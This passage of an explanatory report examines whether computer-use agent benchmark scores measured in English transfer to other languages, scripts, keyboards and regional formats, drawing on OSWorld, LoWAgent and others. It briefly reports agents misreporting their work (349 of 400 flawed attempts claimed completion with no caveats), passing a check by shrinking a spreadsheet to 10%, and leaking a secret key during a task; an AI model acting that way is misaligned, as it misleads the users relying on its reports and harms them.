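# Do computer-use agent evaluations transfer across languages, scripts and input methods?

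## What does an English benchmark score measure, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, with software around it, that carries out tasks by reading a screen or web page and issuing clicks, keystrokes or similar actions. The term covers agents in browsers, on desktops and on phones. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a test for whether the agent completed it. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks whose final state or answer passes the test.

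Most published success rates come from English instructions and English-language software. Someone who works in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese sees different text on the screen and sometimes a mirrored layout, and the same keystrokes can have different effects. Transfer is the extent to which a result measured in English predicts the result under these other conditions. An English score depends on several factors, and a change of language can affect each of them.

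### One task from start to finish

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test of agents in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, includes a small example that shows the whole cycle. The user wants the June total entered in cell C5 of a spreadsheet and the file saved. The agent receives a screenshot showing a column of items (paper, ink, tape), a column of May figures with their total, and a June column with 130, 52 and 18 above an empty cell. The model adds the three numbers, works out where C5 is in the screenshot and calls for a click at (210, 237). It sends the keys 200 and Enter, then calls a "finish" tool. A program with no AI model opens the saved file and checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

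Longer tasks repeat the same loop of observation, decision and action, sometimes hundreds of times. In *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work, the agent returns an action or one of the control words WAIT, FAIL and DONE at every step.

A model working from a screenshot has to make out every letter from pixels. On the web, an agent can also use the page structure (the document object model, or DOM), which is the browser's tree of headings, links, buttons and text. Operating systems keep a similar tree for screen readers, called the accessibility tree, which gives the name and role of each control. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used desktop benchmark, offers agents both a full screenshot and an accessibility tree. Dong, Ma and colleagues point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) that page structure carries meaning that pixels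 may obscure, while screenshots keep visual relationships that accessibility trees lack.

The choice between a tree and a screenshot matters a good deal for other languages. An agent with only a screenshot must read the Devanagari letters of a Hindi button label off the image, while a tree provides the label as text. But a usable tree is not always available. For example, Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas, so an agent cannot get the spreadsheet grid from the page source.

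The model in the example only chose the keys 200 and Enter, and the harness pressed them. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and turns its chosen actions into real input events, and it has a large effect on scores. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a standardised comparison of agents' speed and cost, ran GPT-5.6 Luna in two harnesses. At the low reasoning setting, the model scored 61.8% when called directly and 75.6% inside Codex, OpenAI's agent software. At the medium setting, the direct version scored higher, with 75.6% against 67.6% for Codex. The same team built an application that records the keys and clicks that arrive and compares them with the intended ones, which exposed several input errors in widely used tools.

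The checker is the program or model that decides whether an agent completed a task. OSWorld's checkers examine the final state of the machine, not the steps the agent took to reach it. Many are stricter or more lenient than the task warrants. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the benchmark task by task and found examples of both. One car-rental task fails any agent that doesn't set both times to noon, although the instruction never mentions this. An agent can pass another task, which involves zooming, by shrinking the spreadsheet to an unreadable 10%. Dong, Ma and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and judged 15.3% of the verdicts wrong. In 10.7% of the cases the checker had rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. They reviewed only failures, so their study doesn't estimate how often checkers pass work that should fail.

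Developers can also build a locale into a checker unintentionally. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which describes repairs to OSWorld by XLANG Lab, the group behind the benchmark, lists a fix that stopped penalising differences such as a dollar sign in a currency field. A checker that accepts only one way of writing a number or one English file name can mark correct work in German as wrong.

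A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent gets the same zero whether it misread a Japanese label, clicked beside it, or typed text that never reached the field. *OSWorld-Pro* (Yi Dong, 2026) scores more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals because keyboard errors and missed clicks need different fixes.

### Where English scores stand

OSWorld-Verified is the repaired version of OSWorld, released in July 2025. Most evaluators run 361 of its 369 tasks, omitting the eight that need Google Drive. The human baseline of 72.4% comes from the original study, in which the best model scored 12.24%. Aggarwal and colleagues list recent frontier models between 78.7% and 86.1%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the OSWorld team's official results workbook dated 7 August 2026, lists the Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with neither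 an accessibility tree nor coding actions.

On a 50-task subset that Aggarwal and colleagues chose to represent the full set, GPT-6 Astra averaged 90.8% (plus or minus 1.8) over five runs at low reasoning effort. That figure includes partial credit, so it is not strictly a success rate. Scores on these tasks probably have little room to rise, because Epoch AI estimates that about one in ten has a serious error.

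The successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), is harder. It has 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have an average of 27 checkpoints. The binary score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score also gives credit for passing some of them. At launch in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% binary and 54.8% partial. The newest partial scores, on the offline tasks of a later release, OSWorld 2.1, are far higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

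Strict completion rates are much lower. Steel.dev, which tracks these results, lists 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 in a run for which Anthropic modified the tasks and grading. Comparing scores across releases of the benchmark is also risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, about seven points below its score on 2.1. So a score can differ by that much between two versions of the same benchmark, even when both are in English.

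### Five things that can change

A locale is the combination of language and regional settings that governs text, dates, numbers, sorting and layout. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Arabic, Devanagari or Han characters. An input method is a way of turning keystrokes into text. An English key generally produces a letter, but most people type Chinese or Japanese with an input method editor (IME), software that turns several keystrokes into characters the keyboard has no key for.

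"The same task in Japanese" could therefore mean several different tests. The spreadsheet example can change in five ways, each independent of the others:

| Condition | In the English example | A change to that condition alone |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction language | An English sentence | The user makes the same request in Hindi |
| Interface language | English menus and messages | Excel shows Arabic menus |
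| Language of the content | Paper, Ink, Tape | The item names are in Korean |
| Method of text entry | Keys go straight into the cell | An IME is active, and Enter may confirm provisional text first |
| Regional formats | US number style | 1.234 means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four |

With only two settings for each condition, there are 32 combinations, and an English benchmark covers one. Real users often mix settings. Many people would write to an agent in Hindi while using Excel in English, and a Japanese office may keep English product names in a Japanese spreadsheet. An experiment that changes all the conditions at once can measure the total drop in score for one kind of user, but it cannot show whether a developer should work on the model's Hindi, its reading of the screen or the harness's typing.

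### Three senses of transfer

The plainest sense is that the success rate stays the same. The English gap measures how far it does not. For a language $L$,

$$G_L = S_L - S_{\text{en}}$$

where $S_L$ and $S_{\text{en}}$ are the success rates in that language and in English on matched tasks, and the result is in percentage points. A negative gap means that the agent does worse than in English. Matching is essential, since otherwise the gap also contains any difference in difficulty between two sets of tasks. *LoWAgent* (2026), for instance, has the same 450 text-based tasks on six websites in each of five languages.

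Matched tasks permit a closer look. If there are $N$ of them, and the agent succeeds on $b$ only in language $L$ and on $c$ only in English, then

$$G_L = 100 \times \frac{b - c}{N}$$

The gap can therefore be zero even when results on individual tasks change. An agent could fail 30 tasks it passed in English and pass 30 others it failed in English. Some of these changes are ordinary run-to-run variation, so a second English run is a useful comparison, and a gap of a point or two between single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

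A buyer choosing between products may care less about how high the scores are than about whether the best agent in English is also the best in another language. The following example uses two invented agents and two languages.

| | English | Language X | Gap in X | Language Y | Gap in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 70% | −20 | 62% | −28 |
| Agent B | 84% | 64% | −20 | 74% | −10 |

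Agent A leads Agent B by six points in English. In language X, both agents score 20 points lower than in English, so their English scores overstate how well they perform but still rank them correctly. In language Y, Agent A's score falls by 18 points more than Agent B's, so Agent B scores higher. In general, the order reverses when the leader's score falls more than its rival's by a margin larger than its English lead.

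The top models on English leaderboards are close together. Steel.dev's OSWorld-Verified list has the first three at 86.1%, 85.4% and 85.0%, so the first would rank below the third if switching languages lowered its score by just over a point more. The differences could plausibly be larger than that, because agents rely on the graphical interface to different degrees. In the *OSWorld 2.0* analysis, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its action budget on code, programming interfaces and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface. An agent that mostly writes code uses menus less and might lose less when they are translated, though this is a guess that has not been tested.

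Transfer also applies to safety behaviour, meaning whether the agent refuses harmful requests, ignores instructions that an attacker has planted in a page, and avoids damage while doing the task. This has to be measured separately from success rates. *OSWorld 2.0* has separate checks for side effects on some tasks, and they caught an agent that successfully pushed a project to GitLab but leaked a secret key along with it. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra score within seven points of one another on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, but they score 22.0%, 11.5% and 2.4% respectively on OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark, where lower is better.

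When comparing safety across languages, a lower harm rate can reflect weaker capability rather than better judgement. For example, an agent that has trouble navigating Arabic menus may do less damage in Arabic than in English because it never reaches the risky step.

### Why a high English score does not settle the matter

The 361 OSWorld tasks in the average cover spreadsheets, image editing, browser settings and code editors, but their language and regional settings barely vary. Another thousand English tasks would make the English score more precise without reducing the uncertainty about $G_L$.

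There is still a reasonable case for optimism about transfer. Every OSWorld task runs on Ubuntu Linux, while most people use Windows, but Epoch AI thought this was probably a minor problem. Training on one operating system helps on another, and major developers presumably train on all of them. Large models also learn from text in many languages, so much of their skill may carry over in the same way. The analogy is weakest for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. It also does not apply to faults outside the model, such as a harness that cannot type Chinese properly, which a better model could at most work around.

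Even a faithful translation of OSWorld could understate how much worse agents do at graphical work in other languages. By Epoch AI's count, an agent can do about 15% of the tasks in a terminal alone, and in another 30% it can replace much of the graphical work with commands and scripts. Most commands are the same in every interface language. If scores on those 45% of tasks stayed the same and scores on the rest fell by 20 points, the overall score would fall by only 11 points, but a person who needs the agent to work through menus would face the full 20-point drop.

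The errors agents still make in English also suggest where they may fail in other languages. Artificial Analysis audited seven models on its office tasks, where the best agents score 98%, and found that misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's lost points. A new script affects screen reading most directly. Users also couldn't reliably learn of errors from the agent's own report. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done and mentioning no limitations.

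## Which languages, scripts and input methods do the benchmarks exercise?

A benchmark can be called multilingual even if it changes only one of the five conditions. Translating the instructions takes less work than translating the software, filling it with local content or typing through a local input method.

*MPR-GUI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve benchmarks and datasets, marking which of six languages each covers: English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. Six of the twelve, including OSWorld and the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, are marked only for English. CAGUI, which Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built from Chinese Android apps in *AgentCPM-GUI*, is marked only for Chinese. The other five cover two or more languages.

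A tick for Chinese doesn't show whether the instructions, the screens or both are in Chinese. The ticks also undercount languages, because some have no column. WebMMU, a test of website understanding, covers English, French, German and Spanish but has ticks only for English and French. X-WebAgentBench, which has 2,800 instructions for a single shopping site, covers 14 languages but has only four ticks.

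Another column shows whether the tasks match strictly across languages, and only Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, MPR-GUI-Bench, has a tick there. The comparison no longer represents the field fairly. It includes the older, English-only ScreenSpot but not *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which has matched English and Chinese instructions for testing grounding, or finding the screen element that an instruction refers to. *LoWAgent* has since added matched tasks on working websites. The comparison also omits WebArena, Windows Agent Arena and the Windows benchmark described in *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026).

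The table below splits the ticks into the five conditions. An asterisk marks languages from a second-hand list that doesn't separate instructions from interfaces. A dash marks a condition the second-hand descriptions leave out. "None" under text entry means the agent never types into a running application.

| Benchmark | Instructions | Interface | Content | Text entry | Regional formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
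| OSWorld (369 desktop tasks) | English | English | Mostly English | Simulated keystrokes, unless the agent codes another route | Not varied |
| AndroidWorld (116 phone tasks) | English* | — | — | — | — |
| WebArena (812 web tasks) | English | — | — | — | — |
| Windows Agent Arena (154 desktop tasks) | English | — | — | — | — |
| SPA-Bench (340 phone tasks) | English, Chinese* | — | — | — | — |
| WebMMU (website understanding) | English, French, German, Spanish* | — | — | — | — |
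| X-WebAgentBench (one shopping site) | 14 languages* | — | — | — | — |
| macOSWorld (Mac desktop tasks) | Five languages* | Includes mirrored Arabic | — | — | — |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (1,581 screenshots) | English, Chinese | Same screenshots for both | Same for both | None | Same for both |
| CAGUI (Chinese phone apps) | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | None | Not varied |
| WindowsWorld (181 desktop tasks) | English, Chinese | One language, not named | Includes Chinese files | Simulated keystrokes, which sometimes meet a Chinese IME | Not described |
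| MPR-GUI-Bench (12,936 questions about screenshots) | Six languages | Six languages | Not described | None | Not described |
| LoWAgent (600 tasks on six websites) | Five languages | Five languages | Five languages, with some values fixed | Form values set directly | Numerals and currency, in part |

### The default OSWorld machine

OSWorld's default settings matter more than most because so many published scores come from OSWorld. Users who follow its setup tutorial install Ubuntu 22.04 and choose English as the default language, but the tutorial has no step for the keyboard layout. OSWorld's *Server setup*, a guide for people who configure their own machine, starts from Ubuntu 20.04. Its configuration file specifies a keyboard driver but no layout, and none of its steps sets a locale.

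An English installation would usually have a US keyboard and US date and number formats. But other choices in the installer can change these, and OSWorld's ready-made image may have its own settings. An evaluator who wants to report the locale of an OSWorld run should check it on the machine.

The tutorial also has evaluators turn off interruptions such as update reminders, the screen lock and Chrome's offer to translate a page. This makes runs easier to compare, but it also removes the translation pop-up, which mainly appears when the page and the browser are in different languages. People who work in two languages therefore see it far more often than people who work only in English.

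The sample accessibility-tree element in *Server setup* contains what looks like a Chinese email subject line welcoming the user to a new Outlook.com account. An agent on an English desktop can therefore encounter Chinese text, but the benchmark isn't designed to let evaluators vary this.

Changing the system language would not be enough to produce a German or Japanese OSWorld. In one example from the guide, a checker finds a tab in the email program Thunderbird by its name, "About Profiles". The tab would probably have another name in a translated Thunderbird, so the checker could reject correct work. The tutorial's sample task places its file in a folder called Desktop, which a German installation of Ubuntu normally names Schreibtisch. Some checkers also rely on fixed installation paths. A translator would have to go through the tasks and checkers one by one, which may be partly why researchers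 have tended to build new multilingual benchmarks instead.

### Translated instructions and translated screens

ScreenSpot-Pro isolates the effect of instruction language well because it pairs the same screenshot and target with an English and a Chinese instruction. The screenshots come from 23 applications, most of them professional tools such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB, and people with at least five years' experience of each application labelled the targets. GPT-4 translated every instruction into Chinese, and Li and colleagues, who are fluent in both languages, reviewed the translations. If a model finds the right button from the English instruction but misses it from the Chinese one, the cause must be the instruction's language or its translation, apart from any randomness in the model's output.

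The model only has to point at one element in one image, though. It takes no further steps and enters no text.

WindowsWorld makes a similar change in live tasks, with instructions in both English and Chinese while the machine stays the same. Its 181 tasks run on Windows virtual machines with 17 applications, and about 78% need at least two. Li and colleagues list the single-language interface as a limitation but don't name the language. Some of the files have Chinese names, including a budget spreadsheet that the agent has to open.

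The main WindowsWorld scores probably come from Chinese instructions, with English as the variation, which reverses the usual arrangement. With Chinese instructions, Gemini 3 Flash completes 17.13% of the tasks, exactly its screenshot-only score in the main results.

CAGUI is entirely in Chinese. It is a subset of a larger collection for which annotators carried out tasks on physical phones in more than 30 popular Chinese apps, including shopping, navigation and video apps. Using real phones avoided the limits that emulators place on some app features. This makes CAGUI a good sample of the Chinese app market, but it has no matching English version, so it can't be used to measure the gap between performance in Chinese and English.

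MPR-GUI-Bench has matched versions in six languages. Annotators collected parallel screenshots from iPhones and Android phones, covering 39 everyday scenarios. GPT-4o drafted multiple-choice questions in English, six annotators checked them, and GPT-4o then translated them. Chen and colleagues used a model that can see images for the translation because an ordinary translation system might choose a synonym that doesn't match the label on the screen. If the questions divide evenly, there are 2,156 per language. The interface and the question change language together, so a lower score in Thai could come from either.

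Chen and colleagues argue for static questions because live benchmarks such as macOSWorld introduce differences unrelated to language, such as different layouts and routes through a task. This is a good argument for studying what a model understands, but a weaker one for someone who wants to deploy an agent, because removing the layout differences also removes part of what the user would experience. A user in Cairo gets a mirrored layout along with the Arabic words, and an agent that understands every label but clicks on the wrong side of the window still fails.

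### Rendered screens and parsed text

Among the benchmarks whose construction is clear, LoWAgent is the most thoroughly localized. Each of its six websites uses the same code and underlying records in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic. The interface, product names, posts and comments all change language. Bengali, Hindi and Amharic appear in their own scripts, and Urdu right to left in Nastaliq, a sloping style of Arabic script. Each task has the same correct end state in every language.

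In the 450 text-based tasks, though, a text browser fetches the HTML and gives the agent the address, the title, a numbered list of links and a numbered list of forms instead of a rendered page. To follow the seventh link, the agent writes "click 7". A browser normally mirrors a page only when drawing it, so these lists have no left or right side. The Urdu text tasks therefore test whether a model can read Urdu and plan in it, but not whether it can recognise Nastaliq letters in an image or navigate a mirrored page.

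The other 150 tasks, on three of the websites, add a screenshot of the full page and a reference picture, perhaps of a car or a product, that the agent has to match to an item. Every link and form in the screenshot carries the same number as in the text list, and the agent still acts by giving a number, so it can finish a task without working out the coordinates of an Urdu button. The designers chose pictures that an agent cannot identify from text alone. Matching pictures is therefore probably the hard part, and the agent can still get much of what it needs to read from the text.

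Regional settings are also only partly localized. The shop, the used-car marketplace and the railway site convert prices into local currency, and the designers recalculated the answers that depend on price. Numbers generally appear in local numerals, and many input fields accept either local or Western digits. But the Amharic sites keep Western numerals, and the airline site keeps Western numerals and US dollars in every language. All dates use the international year-month-day format. LoWAgent therefore tests some unfamiliar digits and large price figures, but not ambiguous dates such as 03/04, which could be in March or April.

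Fixed dates, usernames, passwords and coupon codes let one checker work for all five languages. The checker also converts numerals and hidden characters to a standard form before comparing answers. As a result, the benchmark leaves out some of the regional differences that cause trouble in real software.

### macOSWorld

The most promising benchmark for right-to-left layouts is macOSWorld, a set of interactive tasks on Apple's desktop system. *Rank, Don't Regress* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a study of grounding on Urdu web pages, describes macOSWorld's Arabic interfaces as "genuinely mirrored" and reports that the benchmark scores agents by task success. That would make it much closer to using an Arabic desktop than choosing from a numbered list of links is.

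Chen and colleagues list the benchmark as having 201 plus 29 tasks and five languages, with ticks for English, Chinese, French and Russian. Their comparison has no Arabic column, so Arabic could be the fifth. Neither paper lists all five, and the French entry in particular is worth checking against the benchmark itself. Neither paper's description covers how agents enter text, which keyboard layout the machines have, or whether date and number formats change with the language.

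### How the text reaches the application

To enter a Chinese name, a person presses keys, chooses characters and confirms them. Benchmarks often skip this process in various ways.

In OSWorld, according to Epoch AI, models act by writing Python code with pyautogui, a package that controls the mouse and keyboard. WindowsWorld mainly uses the same kind of action. Pyautogui's write command sends separate keystrokes instead of inserting finished text. This works for "June total" on an English machine, but an active Chinese IME can treat the letters as pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese. WindowsWorld includes examples in which this corrupted the agent's input.

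The IME in WindowsWorld seems to be a by-product of how the machines were set up. Li and colleagues don't report a matched run with the IME switched off, so the benchmark reveals the problem but doesn't measure how much it lowers scores. Agents can also bypass the IME. A model that writes Python may be able to put text on the clipboard and paste it, and OSWorld's setup guide installs a clipboard tool called xclip. If one agent entered a sentence by simulated typing and another pasted it, the success rate would not show the difference.

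LoWAgent doesn't use a keyboard. Its "fill" action names a form and its values, and the harness sets the values and submits the form in one step, so an Amharic surname is no harder to enter than an English one if the model can write it. In CAGUI, the model predicts an action, such as typing a given string, and the scorer compares it with what a human annotator did on the recorded screen. The string is never entered into an app, so a keyboard can't alter it. Zhang and colleagues count an exact match only if the action type and all its details are right.

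Text entry of this kind is reasonable in a test of language or planning, but ScreenSpot-Pro, CAGUI, MPR-GUI-Bench and LoWAgent send no keystrokes to an application. Two of them cover the widest range of scripts among the benchmarks with documented designs. A developer could therefore see good results in Thai, Hindi and Urdu without any evidence that the harness can type those languages.

### Combinations that the benchmarks leave out

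For six of the thirteen benchmarks, the documentation is detailed enough to identify missing combinations: OSWorld, ScreenSpot-Pro, CAGUI, WindowsWorld, MPR-GUI-Bench and LoWAgent. None of the six covers any of the following:

- **A change of interface language alone.** ScreenSpot-Pro and WindowsWorld change the instructions over a fixed interface. MPR-GUI-Bench and LoWAgent change both together. No pair of conditions keeps the instruction in English while the menus change, so the cost of translated menus remains unknown.
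- **Several interface languages with real typing.** LoWAgent has live tasks in five languages but sets form values directly. WindowsWorld has simulated typing but only one interface language.
- **Clicking by position on a right-to-left screen.** Urdu in LoWAgent is the only right-to-left language in the six, and its agents choose numbered elements. macOSWorld may fill this gap with its Arabic desktop.
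- **A planned comparison of input methods.** None of the six runs the same tasks with an IME on and off, or with a US layout and then a French or German one.
- **A change of regional formats alone.** LoWAgent changes numerals and currency along with the language. A British user who writes in English but puts the day before the month has no matching test.

Many users face several of these gaps at once. An accountant in Osaka may use software with Japanese menus, type client names through an IME and enter dates by the year of the emperor's reign. Japanese appears in only one of the six benchmarks, as multiple-choice questions about phone screenshots.

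## How much does success fall when the task and the interface are in another language?

*LoWAgent* measures the fall in success most directly, using matched websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Its main results cover eight models on the 450 text-based tasks in each language. Every model scored 1.5 to 34.5 percentage points lower in the other four languages than in English, except that one model scored the same in Hindi.

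### The gaps on six matched websites

The websites are a shop, a discussion forum, a used-car marketplace, a railway ticket office, a government services portal and an airline. The benchmark has 3,000 task instances across the five languages, including the picture tasks. Some tasks ask for a fact, while others require a change such as a booking or a cancelled order. A few are impossible, and for those the agent has to answer "N/A". Agents get 30 or 40 actions per task.

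People wrote the first 30 tasks for each site, and Claude Fable 5.1 helped expand the set. It also helped translate the sites, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Human checkers then carried out each task to confirm it was solvable.

The table gives each model's English success rate and its English gap in the other languages, in percentage points.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
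|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −14.4 | −10.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 52.9% | −9.8 | −12.2 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.1% | −13.1 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | −16.0 | −11.6 | −12.7 | −34.5 |
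| Gemma3-4B | 12.7% | −1.8 | 0.0 | −4.7 | −6.7 |

The first three models are proprietary, and anyone can download the other five. The downloadable models generally lose more, but the drop in points can understate the loss for a weak model, which has few points to lose. In Amharic, Gemma3-4B drops by 6.7 points and Gemini by 7.3, but Gemma3-4B keeps less than half of its English success rate, while Gemini keeps 92%.

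Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, because another 450 tasks on the same sites would have given slightly different scores. For a success rate $p$ on $N$ tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which is 1.7 points for a score of 85% on 450 tasks. The difference between two scores has a larger error, since both are uncertain:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{N}}$$

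Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error. Gemini's margin is just under five points, so chance could explain any one of its losses in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, but probably not its loss in Amharic. The losses of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna exceed their margins in all four languages.

These margins are rough. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but they come from the same tasks, so the true margins are probably narrower. However, the formula doesn't account for how an agent's performance would differ on websites other than the six tested.

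### Does the best model in English stay the best?

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna are from successive generations of OpenAI models, and their English scores are almost equal. The next table shows how far GPT-5.6 Luna leads in each language.

| Language | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | Lead of GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.3% | 83.6% | +1.7 | ±4.7 |
| Bengali | 78.0% | 72.4% | +5.6 | ±5.6 |
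| Hindi | 78.7% | 74.7% | +4.0 | ±5.5 |
| Urdu | 76.0% | 68.0% | +8.0 | ±5.8 |
| Amharic | 68.7% | 68.9% | −0.2 | ±6.1 |

The English lead is eight tasks and could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna's lead in Amharic is a single task, which is too small to show that the order reverses there. In Urdu, GPT-5.6 Luna solves 36 more tasks, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice between the two models therefore matters for a buyer who needs Urdu, even if their English scores make them seem interchangeable.

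The lead is about six points larger in Urdu than in English, but this increase is harder to establish because its margin of error, which combines the errors in four scores, is about 7.5 points. Results for each task would allow a more sensitive comparison.

Among the downloadable models, GPT-OSS-20B leads Gemma3-27B by 11.3 points in English but trails it by 3.3 in Amharic. Chance could explain the small gap in Amharic, but not the loss of the English lead, because the change of nearly 15 points is well outside its margin of error of about nine. Someone who chose GPT-OSS-20B for Amharic because of its English score would probably have gained nothing.

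### Where the losses fall

The overall gap also hides large differences between websites. This table gives the change from English to Urdu on each site, in percentage points.

| Website | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | −1.3 | −32.0 | −46.7 |
| Forum | −4.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Used cars | −1.3 | −6.7 | −5.3 |
| Government portal | −5.3 | 0.0 | −5.3 |
| Railway | −4.0 | −4.0 | −8.0 |
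| Airline | −8.0 | −12.0 | −28.0 |

GPT-6 Luna's overall drop of 15.6 points doesn't describe any of the six sites very well. It completes 70 fewer tasks in total, and the shop and the airline account for 56 of them. Its score on the forum doesn't change. Each site's score is based on only 75 tasks per language, so changes of less than about ten points mean little.

In one example from the shop, the agent sets the price filter and picks a suitable item when working in English. In Bengali, it evidently understands enough to search for the right kind of product, but it skips the filter and chooses an item that breaks the price limit. A user might not notice such an error until the order arrived.

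As with the text tasks, scores on the tasks with pictures are generally lower outside English, and the downloadable models do much worse than the proprietary ones. Gemini, the best model, scores about 60% in English, compared with 86.4% on the text tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of adding images.

### Cookie notices and advertisements

The benchmark also has a version with two interruptions, both translated into all five languages. A cookie notice appears when the agent arrives, and the agent must click a link to close it. On the next page load, an advertisement for an app appears. Its first link, "Install the app", ends the task in failure, while "No thanks" leads back to the page the agent wanted. The agent can't bypass either interruption by going to another address, but it gets two extra steps to deal with them.

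The interruptions changed the three proprietary models' results more than any of the languages did. The table shows these models' success rates with the interruptions, averaged over the six sites.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 20.9% | 17.6% | 18.7% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.3% | 42.4% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.1% |
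| GPT-6 Luna | 64.2% | 67.6% | 68.7% | 58.4% | 64.7% |

Gemini had the highest score in every language without disturbances, but it comes last of the three by a wide margin when they are added, and its English score falls by 75 points. GPT-6 Luna goes from third to first. English scores on the undisturbed website therefore did not predict the ranking on the same website with disturbances, even in English.

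The gap between English and the other languages also changes. GPT-6 Luna's 14.7-point deficit in Amharic disappears, and it does slightly better in Hindi and Bengali than in English, because its scores fell in every language but by 19 points in English and only six in Hindi. Gemini also does better in all four other languages than in English. The scores don't show why the drop was largest in English, or whether Gemini tended to install the app or get stuck at the cookie notice. The gap depends on the test conditions, and it can be small even when results are very poor.

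### Training on a few of the tasks

*LoWAgent* also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B in all five languages on 15 of the 75 text tasks from each site, then tested them on the other 60. During training, the model proposed eight possible actions at each step and received a reward for each one that had the same effect as the action in a reference solution, such as opening the same page.

Success rates rose by around 5% overall, with larger gains in the four other languages than in English. The team takes this as evidence that limited training data causes part of the gap. The larger gains fit that explanation, since a small amount of practice in Amharic should help most if the model has seen little Amharic before.

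But the test tasks came from the same websites as the training tasks, so a model could have learned what particular Amharic buttons do on those six sites without getting better at Amharic elsewhere. Scores outside English also had more room to improve, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 6.4% in Amharic. Training on five sites and testing on the sixth would help separate these effects. Training only in English and testing in Amharic would also help, because any gain would have to come from getting better at using websites in general.

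### Do stronger models close the gap?

These experiments used only small or low-cost models, each at its lowest reasoning setting, so the drop in success from changing language might be smaller for a frontier model with plenty of time to reason. The main tasks also involve no rendered page or typing, so a mirrored layout or a badly configured keyboard couldn't have affected those scores. The drop might be larger for an agent that must click and type.

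*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translates an existing English benchmark into ten languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Hindi and Turkish. Agents use simulated email, calendar and similar apps by calling software tools, without looking at a screen. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages. GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4% to 58.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 62.2% to 53.4%. The seven models tested lost between 8.8 and 18.4 points on average. Only two closely ranked models swapped places, so English rankings seem to transfer better when the differences between models are large.

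Caciolai and colleagues ran a smaller test at several reasoning settings and found that the gap had barely narrowed at the highest. They also compared four sizes of Qwen 3.5. The largest model scored better than the smallest in every language, but English improved more, so the gap grew from 8.1 to 12.7 points. These results make it less likely that the *LoWAgent* gaps come only from its choice of cheap models and settings, though neither study tested any of the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

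Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds also makes the loss look smaller. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 9.1 points by that measure, 14.0 points for a single attempt, and 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. In other languages, the model could often do the task but did it less reliably than in English. Most people run an agent once, so the single-attempt figure is closer to what they would experience.

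### Results from different websites and apps

Other comparisons use different sites or apps for each language. Their gaps can be dramatic, but they are much harder to interpret.

In *GTA*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that crawls public websites and generates questions whose answers require information from at least two pages. They tested agents on English, German, Italian and Japanese sites. The agent Browser Use correctly answered 8.2% of the questions on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website and 6.0% on the National Institutes of Health website. It correctly answered 2.9% on the Japanese site and none on the German and Italian sites. A second agent showed a similar decline.

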